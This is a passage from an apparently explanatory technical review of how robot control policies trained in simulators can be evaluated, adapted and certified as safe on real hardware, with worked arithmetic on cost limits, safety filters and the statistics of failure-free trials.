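$d^\star_\pi$ and $\hat d_\pi$ are the candidate's shares of visits on the real system and in the simulator. Suppose the candidate spends 10% of its simulated time near an obstacle, and 2% of the recorded states are near it. The ratio of the simulated share to the recorded share is 5, and engineers can learn it directly because they have samples of both. If the candidate would spend 12% of its time there on the real system, the remaining factor, the real share divided by the simulated share, is 1.2. This factor is easier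 to learn when the simulator is good because it stays close to 1. To estimate it, the researchers use the recorded real transitions to check that visits to a state balance visits to the states that lead there.

The method was tested on a Kinova arm with recordings of people moving it by remote control. It can use these recordings, which Dejavu could not, because it does not need to know how likely the person collecting the data was to choose each action. Its mean squared error was about 60% lower than that of the simulator alone. Three methods that used only the recordings did worse than the simulator. In sim-to-sim tests, accuracy dropped significantly once the gap between the two systems exceeded 60%.

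All of these experiments concerned reward. The same weights would apply to cost, but Katdare and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 method has high variance and gives no confidence interval, so engineers can't tell how far below the cost limit an estimate has to be. According to *Physical AI*, off-policy evaluation in general can help choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the recorded data do not cover.

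### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

If engineers can afford a few real trials of the candidate, they can use them to correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with a simulated one that copies its setup. The average difference within the pairs then corrects the average of the other simulated trials:

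$$\text{estimate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f'_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the result of a real trial, $f'_i$ the result of its simulated copy, and $f_j$ the result of an additional simulated trial.

Suppose a candidate fails in 4% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it fails five times on the real system (10%) and once in the simulator (2%). The estimated real failure rate is $4+(10-2)=12\%$. This is above 10% because the candidate failed less often in the paired simulated trials than in the 1,000 simulated trials, which suggests that the 50 paired setups were easier than average.

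The correction relies on the simulator failing in the same trials as the real system. The paper's results show how much this matters by comparing, in each row, the variance of the real scores with the variance of the difference between paired scores. The variance of the difference accounts for most of the error when there are many simulated trials.

| Experiment | Paired trials | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences |
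|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, real robot | 60 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, real robot | 60 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, real robot | 60 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| π0, sim-to-sim | 100 | 0.97 | 0.116 | 0.006 |

Diffusion Policy and π0 are robot control policies. For Diffusion Policy, pairing nearly halved the variance, so the simulated trials helped almost as much as another 60 real ones would have. In the third row, pairing doubled the variance, so the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator. The average real score in that row was 0.98, so the simulator had few real failures to match. The same problem is likely with any candidate that is nearly safe enough to deploy, because its failures are rare and may have causes that the simulator leaves out.

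The estimate also remains uncertain when there are few real trials. If the one simulated failure in the example happened in a trial that also failed on the real system, a rough 95% interval runs from 4% to 20%. The simulated trials add almost nothing to this uncertainty, so running 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

Unlike Dejavu, this method requires running the candidate on the real system before anyone knows whether it is safe. The 50 paired trials in the example included five failures on the real system. That may be acceptable when a robot arm drops a block, but engineers testing a walking robot would first need a way to make falls harmless, such as a harness.

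## Adapting on the real system while staying within the limit

A policy that passes its test may still perform poorly on the real system, and wear or a new load can make it unsafe later. Engineers can then let the policy adapt using data from the real system. But the system has to run to produce that data, and until there is enough of it, the system runs on the uncorrected policy.

Suppose engineers count falls to find out whether the walking robot falls with probability 0.01 or 0.02 per step. In 1,000 steps, standing the robot up again after each fall, they should see about 10 falls or about 20. If they use 15 as the cutoff, they will still be wrong roughly one time in ten.

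Most adaptation methods therefore learn from ordinary movements. A weak motor responds weakly on every step, so the robot can discover the weakness long before it falls. But ordinary movements don't show what a fall looks like. The 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that some real exploration would always be necessary. It suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring conservatively in reality, for example by flying a quadcopter high enough that a person or another policy has time to rescue it.

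*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows that a simulator learned from data without failures can make unsafe policies look safe. The audit rebuilt a learned simulator of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 recorded steps that included no falls. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, and policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes. Outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. Inside the learned simulators, their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy trained by the model's original developers. A version with five prediction networks made the opposite error, predicting a fall in every episode by about step 17.

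The cost limit is also ambiguous while a policy is changing. If five successive policies have real cost values of 12, 8, 5, 4 and 3, the first two exceed a limit of 5, the last three meet it, and the average is 6.4. A proof that learning converges to a safe policy allows the early violations, but a guarantee that holds throughout learning has to cover every policy, including the first.

A method that changes less on the real system needs less data but can fix fewer errors. The smallest change is to switch between policies that are already trained. Engineers can also use a single policy that infers hidden parameters such as friction, correct the dynamics model that checks the policy's actions, or retrain the policy itself.

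### Choosing among finished policies

Kaushik and colleagues introduced SafeAPT in 2022. It starts with policies trained in simulation and, according to Tangri and Calliess, selects among them using safe Bayesian optimization on real data. In this kind of search, a statistical model predicts each policy's real performance and cost, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The robot runs only policies whose predicted cost is below the limit even at the upper end of its uncertainty range, and each run updates the predictions for the other policies.

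Suppose the cost limit is 5, and the simulator predicts a cost of 2 for policy A and 4 for policy B. The engineers assume that the real costs differ from these predictions by normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two policies' errors have a correlation of 0.8. They allow a policy to run only if its predicted cost plus two standard deviations is at most 5. That sum is 4 for A and 6 for B, so only A may run.

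The robot can learn about B by running only A. If enough runs show that A's real cost is 1.5, the prediction for B drops to 3.6 and its standard deviation falls to 0.6, so the sum is 4.8 and B may run. If A's real cost is 2.5, the sum for B is 5.6 and B may not run.

This search can fail if the assumed correlation between policies doesn't hold. Both policies may share an error in motor strength, but if B also crosses a greasy patch that A never reaches, A's cost doesn't reflect the patch's effect. At least one policy also has to be safe before the search begins, and the search can only find good behaviour that some policy in the collection already has. Dejavu avoids the trial runs by testing each candidate on the baseline's recordings.

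### Inferring the hidden parameters

A single policy can control many versions of a system if its input describes the version it is controlling. On the slope described earlier, the cart with the full-strength motor needs an action of −0.3 to stay in place, and the one with the half-strength motor needs −0.6. A policy that receives the motor's strength as an input can choose the right action for each cart.

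In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) give the policy a description of the system inferred from its own experience. They train in many randomized simulators, where a neural network called an encoder turns recorded transitions, with their rewards and costs, into a short list of numbers $z$. The encoder learns whatever helps predict the reward and cost values, and is not told to report friction or mass. Each transition contributes a normal distribution over $z$, and the encoder multiplies these distributions, so its estimate becomes more certain with more data. On the real system, the encoder computes an estimate $\hat z$ from the transitions so far, and the policy chooses actions based on the current state and $\hat z$.

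Their bound on the cost is

$$J_c(\pi\mid\hat z)\le d+L_c\,\varepsilon(N_{\text{real}}),\qquad \varepsilon(N_{\text{real}})=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat z-z^\star\rVert\big].$$

$J_c$ is the cost value, written $C$ in earlier sections, and $d$ is the cost limit. $N_{\text{real}}$ is the number of real transitions, $z^\star$ is the correct description of the real system, and $\varepsilon$ is the expected distance between the estimate and $z^\star$. $L_c$ bounds how fast the cost value changes with $z$, unlike the earlier Lipschitz constant, which was for changes in the state.

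The product $L_c\,\varepsilon$ is the possible excess over the limit. Han and Feng assume only that it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. If each transition added an independent error, the excess would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{real}}}$. With $d=10$, $L_c=4$ and an error of 0.5 after 100 transitions, the bound would be 12, falling to 11 after 400 transitions and 10.5 after 1,600. The excess probably shrinks more slowly in practice, because consecutive transitions are similar and data from a robot standing still contain little information about its motors.

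The proof assumes that the policy meets the limit in the real environment, $J_c(\pi\mid z^\star)\le d$, which is most of what engineers want to know. The justification is that the policy met the limit in training and the real environment belongs to the range of training environments. Read literally, the proof then bounds the cost in the environment that $\hat z$ describes, which isn't useful. The bound makes sense if $J_c(\pi\mid\hat z)$ means the real cost of a policy that acts on $\hat z$. It then covers the risk of not yet knowing which simulated version matches the real system, but not the risk that none of them does. For example, if every training version has a level rail, no value of $z$ describes a sloped one, however many transitions the encoder receives.

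### Starting cautiously and relaxing later

To offset the excess, Han and Feng make the policy more cautious while $\hat z$ is uncertain. Their value networks predict the distribution of future reward and cost instead of just the average. Early on, the method scores an action by its average cost over the costliest outcomes, those above a quantile $q$. If an action leads to a cost of 4 or 12 with equal probability, its average of 8 is within a limit of 10. With $q=0.5$, only the worse half counts, so the action scores 12 and the method steers the policy toward a less costly one. As $\hat z$ improves, $q$ falls and the average includes more of the less costly outcomes.

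The cautious policy meets the limit if it lowers the cost by at least $L_c\,\varepsilon$. Han and Feng prove that a suitable $q$ exists once $N_{\text{real}}$ exceeds some threshold $N_{\min}$. The theorem doesn't cover the start of deployment, when the least information about the real system is available. Han and Feng also assume without proof that caution lowers the cost by a strictly positive amount. In practice, they choose $q$ by measuring the relevant quantities in simulation and assuming that these carry over to the real system.

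The search for a gentler action weakens the guarantee further. The policy starts from its usual action and adjusts it in small steps until the cost of the worst outcomes meets the limit or it reaches the maximum number of steps. But the system applies only a fraction $q$ of the adjustment. If the usual action is 0.8, the adjusted action is 0.4, and $q=0.25$, the system receives 0.7, and the cost of that action's worst outcomes may exceed the limit.

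Han and Feng used generated environments in place of a physical system, training on 2,048 and testing on 64 new ones, with ten random seeds each. In PointGoal2, a simulated robot drives to a goal past hazards. In the driving task, an automated car follows a human-driven one and tries to smooth out its changes of speed. The table gives the averages in the test environments.

| Method | PointGoal2, reward | PointGoal2, cost (limit 10) | Driving, reward | Driving, cost (limit 20) |
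|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred description | 49.6 | 8.9 | 364.9 | 16.8 |
| One simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284.4 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405.3 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 279.9 | 18.5 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366.0 | 27.8 |

Only the new method met both limits on average. On PointGoal2 it earned just over half the reward of the policy trained in one simulator, but that policy reached three times the limit. Rewards in the driving task varied by 160 to 276 around each average, so the ranking of the methods by reward means little there.

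As with domain randomization, an average cost of 16.8 over 64 environments can include some environments where the cost exceeds 20. The reported spread around that average was 3.3, so some runs probably did exceed 20. Some test environments were deliberately outside the training range, where the theorem doesn't apply. The method kept the average cost below the limit there too, including at the highest of three levels of difference.

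A comparison over time is better evidence for the cautious start. On PointGoal2, Han and Feng removed the caution and started the policy with its average-cost estimates. The cost exceeded the limit at first, then fell as $\hat z$ improved. With the caution, the cost stayed below the limit throughout. The quantile $q$ settled near 0.25 instead of zero because $q$ had almost no effect on the cost below that value.

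Han and Feng leave changing environments to future work. If a car drives from dry road onto ice, the encoder still uses transitions from the dry road, and multiplying in more distributions makes its wrong estimate increasingly certain. Discarding old data would help the encoder adjust to the change but make its estimate less certain the rest of the time.

### Correcting the dynamics model behind a safety filter

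*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) presents SafeDPA, a four-phase method that also infers a description of the environment but uses it to check each action before the robot takes it. A safety filter keeps the policy's action if the predicted next state is safe and otherwise replaces it with the closest action predicted to lead to a safe state.

1. In simulation, a robot takes random actions while friction, load or wind changes at every step. An encoder turns these conditions into a description $z$, and two networks $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ learn to predict the next state as $\hat s'=\hat f(s,z)+\hat g(s,z)\,a$. The team then freezes the encoder and trains a policy that receives $s$ and $z$.
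2. The real robot can't observe the conditions directly. The team therefore trains another network, still in simulation, to estimate $z$ from the last few states and actions.
3. A small set of real recordings corrects $\hat f$, $\hat g$ and the estimate $\hat z$. The policy itself doesn't change.
4. On the real robot, the policy proposes an action at each step, and the filter checks it with the corrected model.

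An earlier method, rapid motor adaptation (RMA), trains the encoder together with the policy. Xiao and colleagues found that the resulting description didn't contain enough information to predict the dynamics accurately, so in phase 1 they train the encoder separately, on prediction.

The filter relies on a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is zero or more in a set of safe states. For a cart approaching a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. SafeDPA uses functions of the form $h(s)=p^\top s+b$ and solves

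$$\min_a\;\lVert a-\pi(s,\hat z)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\hat s')\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s)+m.$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step, and $m$ is a margin for prediction errors. Because $\hat s'$ and $h$ are both linear in the action, a computer can solve the problem within one control step. If the real next state also satisfies $h(s')\ge(1-\eta)h(s)$ at every step, then $h$ never drops below zero and the robot stays in the safe set, which is a stricter requirement than a cost limit.

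Suppose the half-strength cart is 0.45 from the wall and the policy proposes an action of 0.8. With $\eta=0.8$ and $m=0.05$, the filter allows only actions that the model predicts will leave the cart at least 0.14 from the wall. If the model predicts that an action $a$ moves the cart by $0.5a$, the filter lowers the action to 0.62. If the true factor is 0.55, the cart still stops 0.11 from the wall. But if the true factor is 1, the cart moves by 0.62 and hits the wall.

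A large enough margin would prevent this. For actions up to 1, an error of 0.5 in the factor calls for $m=0.5$. The filter would then make the cart back away from the wall, even when its motor really is weak. Fine-tuning the model is useful because it permits a smaller margin. A margin that covers all the errors in SafeDPA is

$$m\ge\max_i|p_i|\,\big(e_f+e_g A+e_z(L_f+L_gA)\big),$$

where $e_f$, $e_g$ and $e_z$ are the largest errors in $\hat f$, $\hat g$ and $\hat z$, $A$ is the largest action, and $L_f$ and $L_g$ limit how fast the learned functions change with $z$.

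The published theorem differs from this in two places, apparently by mistake. It subtracts the margin, which would loosen the filter, whereas the method's filter adds it. It also multiplies the model errors by the sum of the entries of $p$. For a wall ahead of the cart that sum is −1, so larger model errors would shrink the margin. Both are easy to fix, but the corrected theorem still requires upper bounds on the errors in every state the robot might reach. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to get and suggest estimating the margin statistically from the fine-tuning data.

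The theorem also assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable action. A car that travels at 2 m/s and receives 20 commands a second covers 10 cm between commands. If the filter uses only the distance to the obstacle, it may start braking too late for the car to stop. Engineers have to choose $h$ so that the car has enough room to brake from every state classified as safe, and this choice again depends on the real dynamics.

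### How SafeDPA performed

Xiao and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated pendulum in wind that had a fixed strength but could come from any direction. A policy took random actions, and the filter had to keep the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. With SafeDPA, the pendulum never exceeded this limit. The same filter was reliable only in some winds when its model was trained on one wind direction, or on all directions without adaptation. In a navigation task where an unknown force pushed a simulated robot, SafeDPA had a safety rate of 97.5%. Two standard learning algorithms reached the goal slightly more often but frequently broke the safety constraint.

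The hardware test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle. It drove alone or with a cardboard box or chair attached. To collect the fine-tuning data, the team sent the car fixed commands to drive in circles on open ground, where a wrong prediction could not cause a collision. This took about 17 minutes at 20 steps a second, producing 0.1% as many steps as the 20 million in simulation. The fine-tuning data included no driving with the box or chair.

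| Safety rate | Car alone | With box | With chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| RMA with a collision penalty | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning also made the model's predictions about ten times as accurate on real trajectories from all three conditions. The uncorrected model had overestimated how far the car would travel. Fine-tuning added about 70% of SafeDPA's average advantage over RMA, and the uncorrected model and filter provided the rest. Fine-tuning on harmless movements therefore also helped near the obstacle, presumably because the same errors in friction and inertia affected predictions in both situations.

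Xiao and colleagues overstate the result. They claim in the abstract that SafeDPA increases the safety rate by 300% over the baselines, but the average rates in their table are 0.88 for SafeDPA and 0.33 for RMA, an increase of about 165%. They don't give the number of runs behind each rate, so some of the differences may be due to chance. SafeDPA's safety rate was lowest for the car alone, the condition closest to the fine-tuning data. The rate would have been 1.00 if the theorem's assumptions had held on the real car, so either the prediction errors exceeded the margin or the filter could not find a safe action in time.

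### Filters that rely less on the simulator

Later work reduces the part of the system that has to be correct. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to interpret instructions and navigate, and a separate filter that uses safety sensors to block dangerous actions. Engineers verify the filter mathematically before deployment, and they certified 77.1% of its possible inputs as safe. In 18 episodes on a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, the robot had no collisions with the filter on, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases.

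The policy succeeded less often than in simulation, which suggests that the sim-to-real gap affected it, but its mistakes caused no collisions. The guarantee depends on calibrated safety sensors and doesn't cover dangers they can't detect. Zero collisions in 18 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

*SafeLoop* (2026) uses a risk predictor to sort camera images into four risk categories, and a second component, trained in simulation, to decide when the robot should return to an earlier safe position. The policy then tries again, and because its actions are partly random, it may choose safer ones. Only the risk predictor needed real data, in the form of labelled images. In three tasks with a pair of robot arms, including folding cloth and stacking cups, this method reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate. Each task had 25 real trials. Returning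 to an earlier position makes sense for an arm above a table, but a walking robot that has begun to fall cannot do so.

A filter may also react too late on real hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that this can happen even when the policy keeps its success rate after transfer. The policy may also keep avoiding collisions but lose the room it needs to recover. Engineers therefore have to test the filter's timing as well as its decisions on the real system.

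### An intermediate stage between simulator and deployment

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, a method from 2023, trains one policy for the task and another as a backup that only avoids failure. It adds a "Lab" stage for practice under more realistic conditions, where a shield checks the task policy's actions and hands control to the backup when one looks unsafe.

The backup doesn't minimise an expected sum of costs. It learns the largest distance to failure that it can maintain over the rest of the run. For a deterministic system, the simplest version of this safety value satisfies

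$$V(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\,\max_a V(s')\big\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the current distance to failure, negative after a failure. Suppose a cart is 2 metres from a drop and slides 0.6 per step, but its motor can push it back by only 0.5. Its current distance is 2, but it will go over the edge whatever it does, so $V$ is negative. A shield based on $\ell$ would wait until the cart was near the drop. One based on $V$ would keep the cart off the slope, provided the dynamics used to learn $V$ were right.

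Before real deployment, the method uses PAC-Bayes theory to calculate a lower bound on expected performance. The bound applies to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the Lab environments, so it can show that the policy hasn't merely memorised them. It doesn't cover a real environment outside that distribution. The Lab stage splits the gap between simulator and deployment into two smaller steps, and only the second puts the real system at risk.

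### Retraining the policy with a safe fallback

Changing the policy itself on the real system can fix the most errors but also brings the most risk. Wendl et al. (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, limit the risk with a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier recordings. Their method, SOOPER, learns a dynamics model that also estimates its own uncertainty. SOOPER is optimistic about reward, so the robot tries uncertain actions that may turn out well, but it is pessimistic about danger and falls back on the cautious policy when necessary.

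Such a fallback can enforce a cost limit by keeping a running budget. At each step, the robot adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the cautious policy took over after the next action. Suppose the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot may try the action. If the estimate is 3.2, the total is 5.2 and the cautious policy has to take over now. This switch happens before any violation, whereas the guide policy of Zubia and colleagues takes over only after the first cost.

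In SOOPER, a training run ends when the cautious policy takes over, so the learning policy loses the reward it might have earned later. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can do so safely, and standard reinforcement learning is enough to train it. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy, and they report successful tests on benchmarks and hardware.

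The proof requires regularity assumptions and a fallback policy that is cautious enough. If the fallback comes from a simulator, its safety depends on the same dynamics mismatch that the robot is trying to learn about. Engineers could train it with a margin such as SPiDR's, or use a baseline policy that has already run safely. The pessimistic estimate also has to be right about states the robot hasn't visited, and it can be too pessimistic, as the five-network simulator of the ANYmal shows. If the model predicts that every new action will end in a fall, the robot keeps using the fallback and learns nothing new.

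The conservative and adaptive penalty described earlier takes its correction from the cost the real system incurs. A simple version of the rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(\hat C_k-d)\big\},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the penalty on uncertain steps, $\hat C_k$ is the measured cost of the current policy, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a limit of 5, $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=10$, a measured cost of 7 raises the penalty to 14. If the next policy has a cost of 4, it drops to 12. The rule finds a suitable margin without anyone knowing the size of the mismatch, but it raises the penalty only after a measured violation. It is safest to start with a large penalty and let the rule lower it, with enough runs per update that a lucky low cost doesn't relax the penalty too soon.

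### Carrying the simulator's value function over

Other methods use the simulator mainly to make real learning faster. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses it to learn how to explore. Simulation-guided fine-tuning, from 2025, carries the simulator's value function over to the real system. A standard way to use such a function $\hat V$ is to replace the reward of each real step with

$$r(s,a)+\gamma \hat V(s')-\hat V(s).$$

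The robot then gets immediate credit for reaching a state from which the simulated robot did well, even if the task's own reward comes much later. The extra terms cancel over a complete run except for $-\hat V$ of the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best, but they can greatly reduce the real practice needed to find that policy.

This gives no guarantee about cost. $\hat V$ estimates future reward, and it may be high in states that are dangerous only on the real system. The jump over the greasy patch would get a high value on the real cart because it worked in simulation. A robot that learns faster usually falls fewer times in total, but it can still exceed its cost limit while learning.

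Engineers could also carry over a cost value function, but it would bring the simulator's errors with it. Suppose they use the real dynamics for the first $H$ steps and the simulator's estimate after that. For the robot that falls with probability 0.02 in reality and 0.01 in the simulator, the estimated cost value with $H=5$ is 0.521, which is below the limit of 0.6 even though the real value is 0.664. With $H=50$, the estimate rises to 0.628, correctly showing that the policy exceeds the limit. A short horizon makes learning fast because most of the estimate comes from the simulator, but this also leaves most of the simulator's error in the estimated cost.

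## Judging a claim of safe transfer

Suppose a team reports that its policy transferred safely from the simulator to the real system. A reviewer can examine the claim with five questions:

1. What counts as a violation?
2. Which dynamics does the claim cover?
3. What real data did the team use?
4. Did the team tune any settings on the system it then used for the test?
5. How many independent real trials did it run?

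The number of trials comes last because it means little until the reviewer knows what the trials tested.

### What counts as a violation

Success at the task is a poor guide to safety. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to fly a quadrotor to a target past cylindrical obstacles. One policy, trained for comparison, reached the target in all 10,240 simulated test runs but flew through an obstacle in 99% of them. It could still reach the target because the simulator does not stop a drone that hits an obstacle.

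A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost while committing serious violations in some runs. If 2% of runs have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of 0, the mean is 1, which meets a limit of 1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee covers the expected cost, not the cost of every run.

Engineers can instead limit the probability of any violation during a run, or the average cost of the worst runs. The second quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses because the mean misses rare, costly runs. If $Z$ is the cost of a run and $\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z)$ is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs, the three limits are

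$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le d,\qquad \Pr(\text{any violation})\le\delta,\qquad \text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Z)\le d.$$

Two policies with the same mean can differ greatly on the other measures:

| Policy | Mean cost | Runs with a violation | Mean cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% of runs cost 50 | 0.5 | 1% | 10 |
| B: half of the runs cost 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

With $d=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, A meets the limit on the probability of a violation but not the limit on the worst runs, and B does the reverse. The probability is the right thing to limit if any contact with an obstacle destroys the drone. The worst runs matter more if the harm grows with the cost, as it does the longer a motor overheats.

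A limit on the mean cost gives only weak protection against bad runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that the CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a mean cost of 1 allows the worst 5% of runs to have an average cost of 20. A CVaR limit is stronger, because if the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of at most 1, no more than 5% of runs can have a cost above 1.

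An expected-cost limit can also limit the probability of a violation if the cost is chosen to count unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives each unsafe step a cost of about 1. Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that number below $\delta$ therefore keeps the probability below $\delta$, but it is stricter than necessary. Policy A, for example, has a violation in only 1% of runs, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

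Discounting weakens this guarantee. Suppose engineers allow an expected cost of $\delta/N$ at each of the $N$ steps in a run and apply the same discount to the allowance and the cost. Mestres and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation is then at most

$$\delta\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

Mestres and colleagues' humanoid robot acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so $N=500$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 30, so a limit meant to keep the probability of a violation below 1% guarantees only that it is below 30%, because a violation at the last step adds only 0.0066 to the discounted cost. Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint 30 times stricter. They still trained with a cumulative cost, because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning.

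Adding up costs can also make a collision look less serious than a long flight close to an obstacle. Tan and colleagues measured this with a cost that rises as the drone approaches an obstacle. When they compared a simulated run that had a collision with one that didn't, the collision run had the higher summed cost only about 70% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They trained their policy with a smooth approximation of the highest cost at any step, and this measure ranked such pairs correctly 99.8% of the time.

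The claim also needs a confidence level, which is separate from the limit. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) points out that a 99th-percentile limit allows 1% of cases to exceed the budget, while the confidence level controls the chance that engineers wrongly approve a policy based on the data. A 95% confidence level does not mean that 95% of runs are safe.

### Which dynamics the claim covers

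A claim that a policy tolerates extra load or a cluttered room should state the range of loads or clutter it covers. *CARO* (2026), a method for four-legged robots, added at most 3 kg to the robot during training in simulation. One test then added 5.6 kg to each simulated robot in mid-walk, doubling the mass of its torso. Such a test can support a claim about heavier loads, but only on the terrain and at the speed tested.

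Tan and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles in their simulated course to eight and placed them closer together. The policy still reached the target in 99% of runs. But in the worst 5%, the drone's centre went at least 19 cm into an obstacle, so the safety result from the original course did not carry over.

According to *Physical AI*, engineers have to recheck how well a simulator agrees with the real system whenever the policy or the conditions change. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 40% of real trials and 31% of simulated ones. A policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 35% of real trials and 39% of simulated ones. For both policies, the simulated success rate was within nine percentage points of the real one, but the policy that did better in simulation did worse in real trials.

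Even the ranking of policies on the real system may be due to chance. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and a five-point difference would take well over a thousand.

### Real data and tuning

A team may describe its transfer as zero-shot even though real data influenced the simulator. Engineers may have measured the motors' response, fitted the friction, or chosen the randomization ranges after watching earlier policies fail. *Physical AI* argues that claims of transfer should account for all such data. The reviewer also needs to know whether the team tuned its method on the same system it used for testing. For example, As and colleagues adjusted SPiDR's penalty on the real robots.

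Choosing between finished policies is another form of tuning. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail in 20% of real runs, and tests each one ten times. A single policy has an 11% chance of passing all ten tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 90%. If the team reports only that policy, it will look much safer than it is.

The simplest remedy is to run new trials of the chosen policy. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* instead uses confidence bounds that hold for all the candidates at once. In this example, a simple bound of this kind would divide the 5% error probability by 20, so a policy would need 20 clean trials instead of ten to support the same claim. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes replacing this "cherry-picking" by choosing a policy based on its estimated worst case. This avoids selecting on real results,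 but the team still needs real trials to verify the chosen policy.

### The arithmetic of failure-free trials

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
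|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten clean trials are therefore compatible with a policy that fails in a quarter of its runs.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies from test runs, needs about 45 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The same calculation gives 77 runs if one fails and 105 if two fail. The team has to choose the number of runs before testing or use a test that allows for repeated checks, as Dejavu does.

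An expected-cost limit needs a slightly different calculation, because a single run's cost can far exceed the limit. If 1% of runs have a cost of 50, ten trials have a 90% chance of including none of them. To show that the mean cost is at most 1 when a run's cost can reach 50, the team has to show that at most 2% of runs have any cost, which takes 149 trials with no cost. SPiDR's five trials on the race car and ten on the Go1 were therefore too few to rule out rare runs with a high cost.

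All of these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated when they share equipment or operators, or run continuously. Suppose a team runs ten trials on each of three days, and the condition of the floor each day determines whether the robot slips. The 30 trials then provide only three independent results, so the upper bound is 63% instead of 9.5%.

### A quadrotor with no recorded collisions

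The study by Tan and colleagues shows how much these details matter. Without retraining their final policy, they tested it in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, where it ran with PX4, the flight-control software they also used on the real drone. Across 100 runs, the deepest incursion into an obstacle in each run averaged 0.1 mm in the training simulator and 18.8 mm in Gazebo, where the worst run reached 97.1 mm.

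The mean and standard deviation together give a minimum for the number of runs with an incursion. For non-negative numbers with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above zero is at least $m^2/(m^2+\sigma^2)$. In Gazebo, $\sigma$ was 21.7 mm, so at least 43 of the 100 runs entered an obstacle. The figures for the training simulator could come from a single run with an incursion of about 12 mm.

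The team then flew "10% of the sim-to-sim test cases" on a real quadrotor and recorded no incursions. The paper does not state the number of flights, but 10% of 100 cases is ten flights if each case was flown once, which puts the upper bound on the real failure rate at 26%. Still, a drone that entered obstacles in 43% of runs would have only a 0.4% chance of ten clean flights, so if the ten cases were typical, the real drone probably did better than the simulated one in Gazebo.

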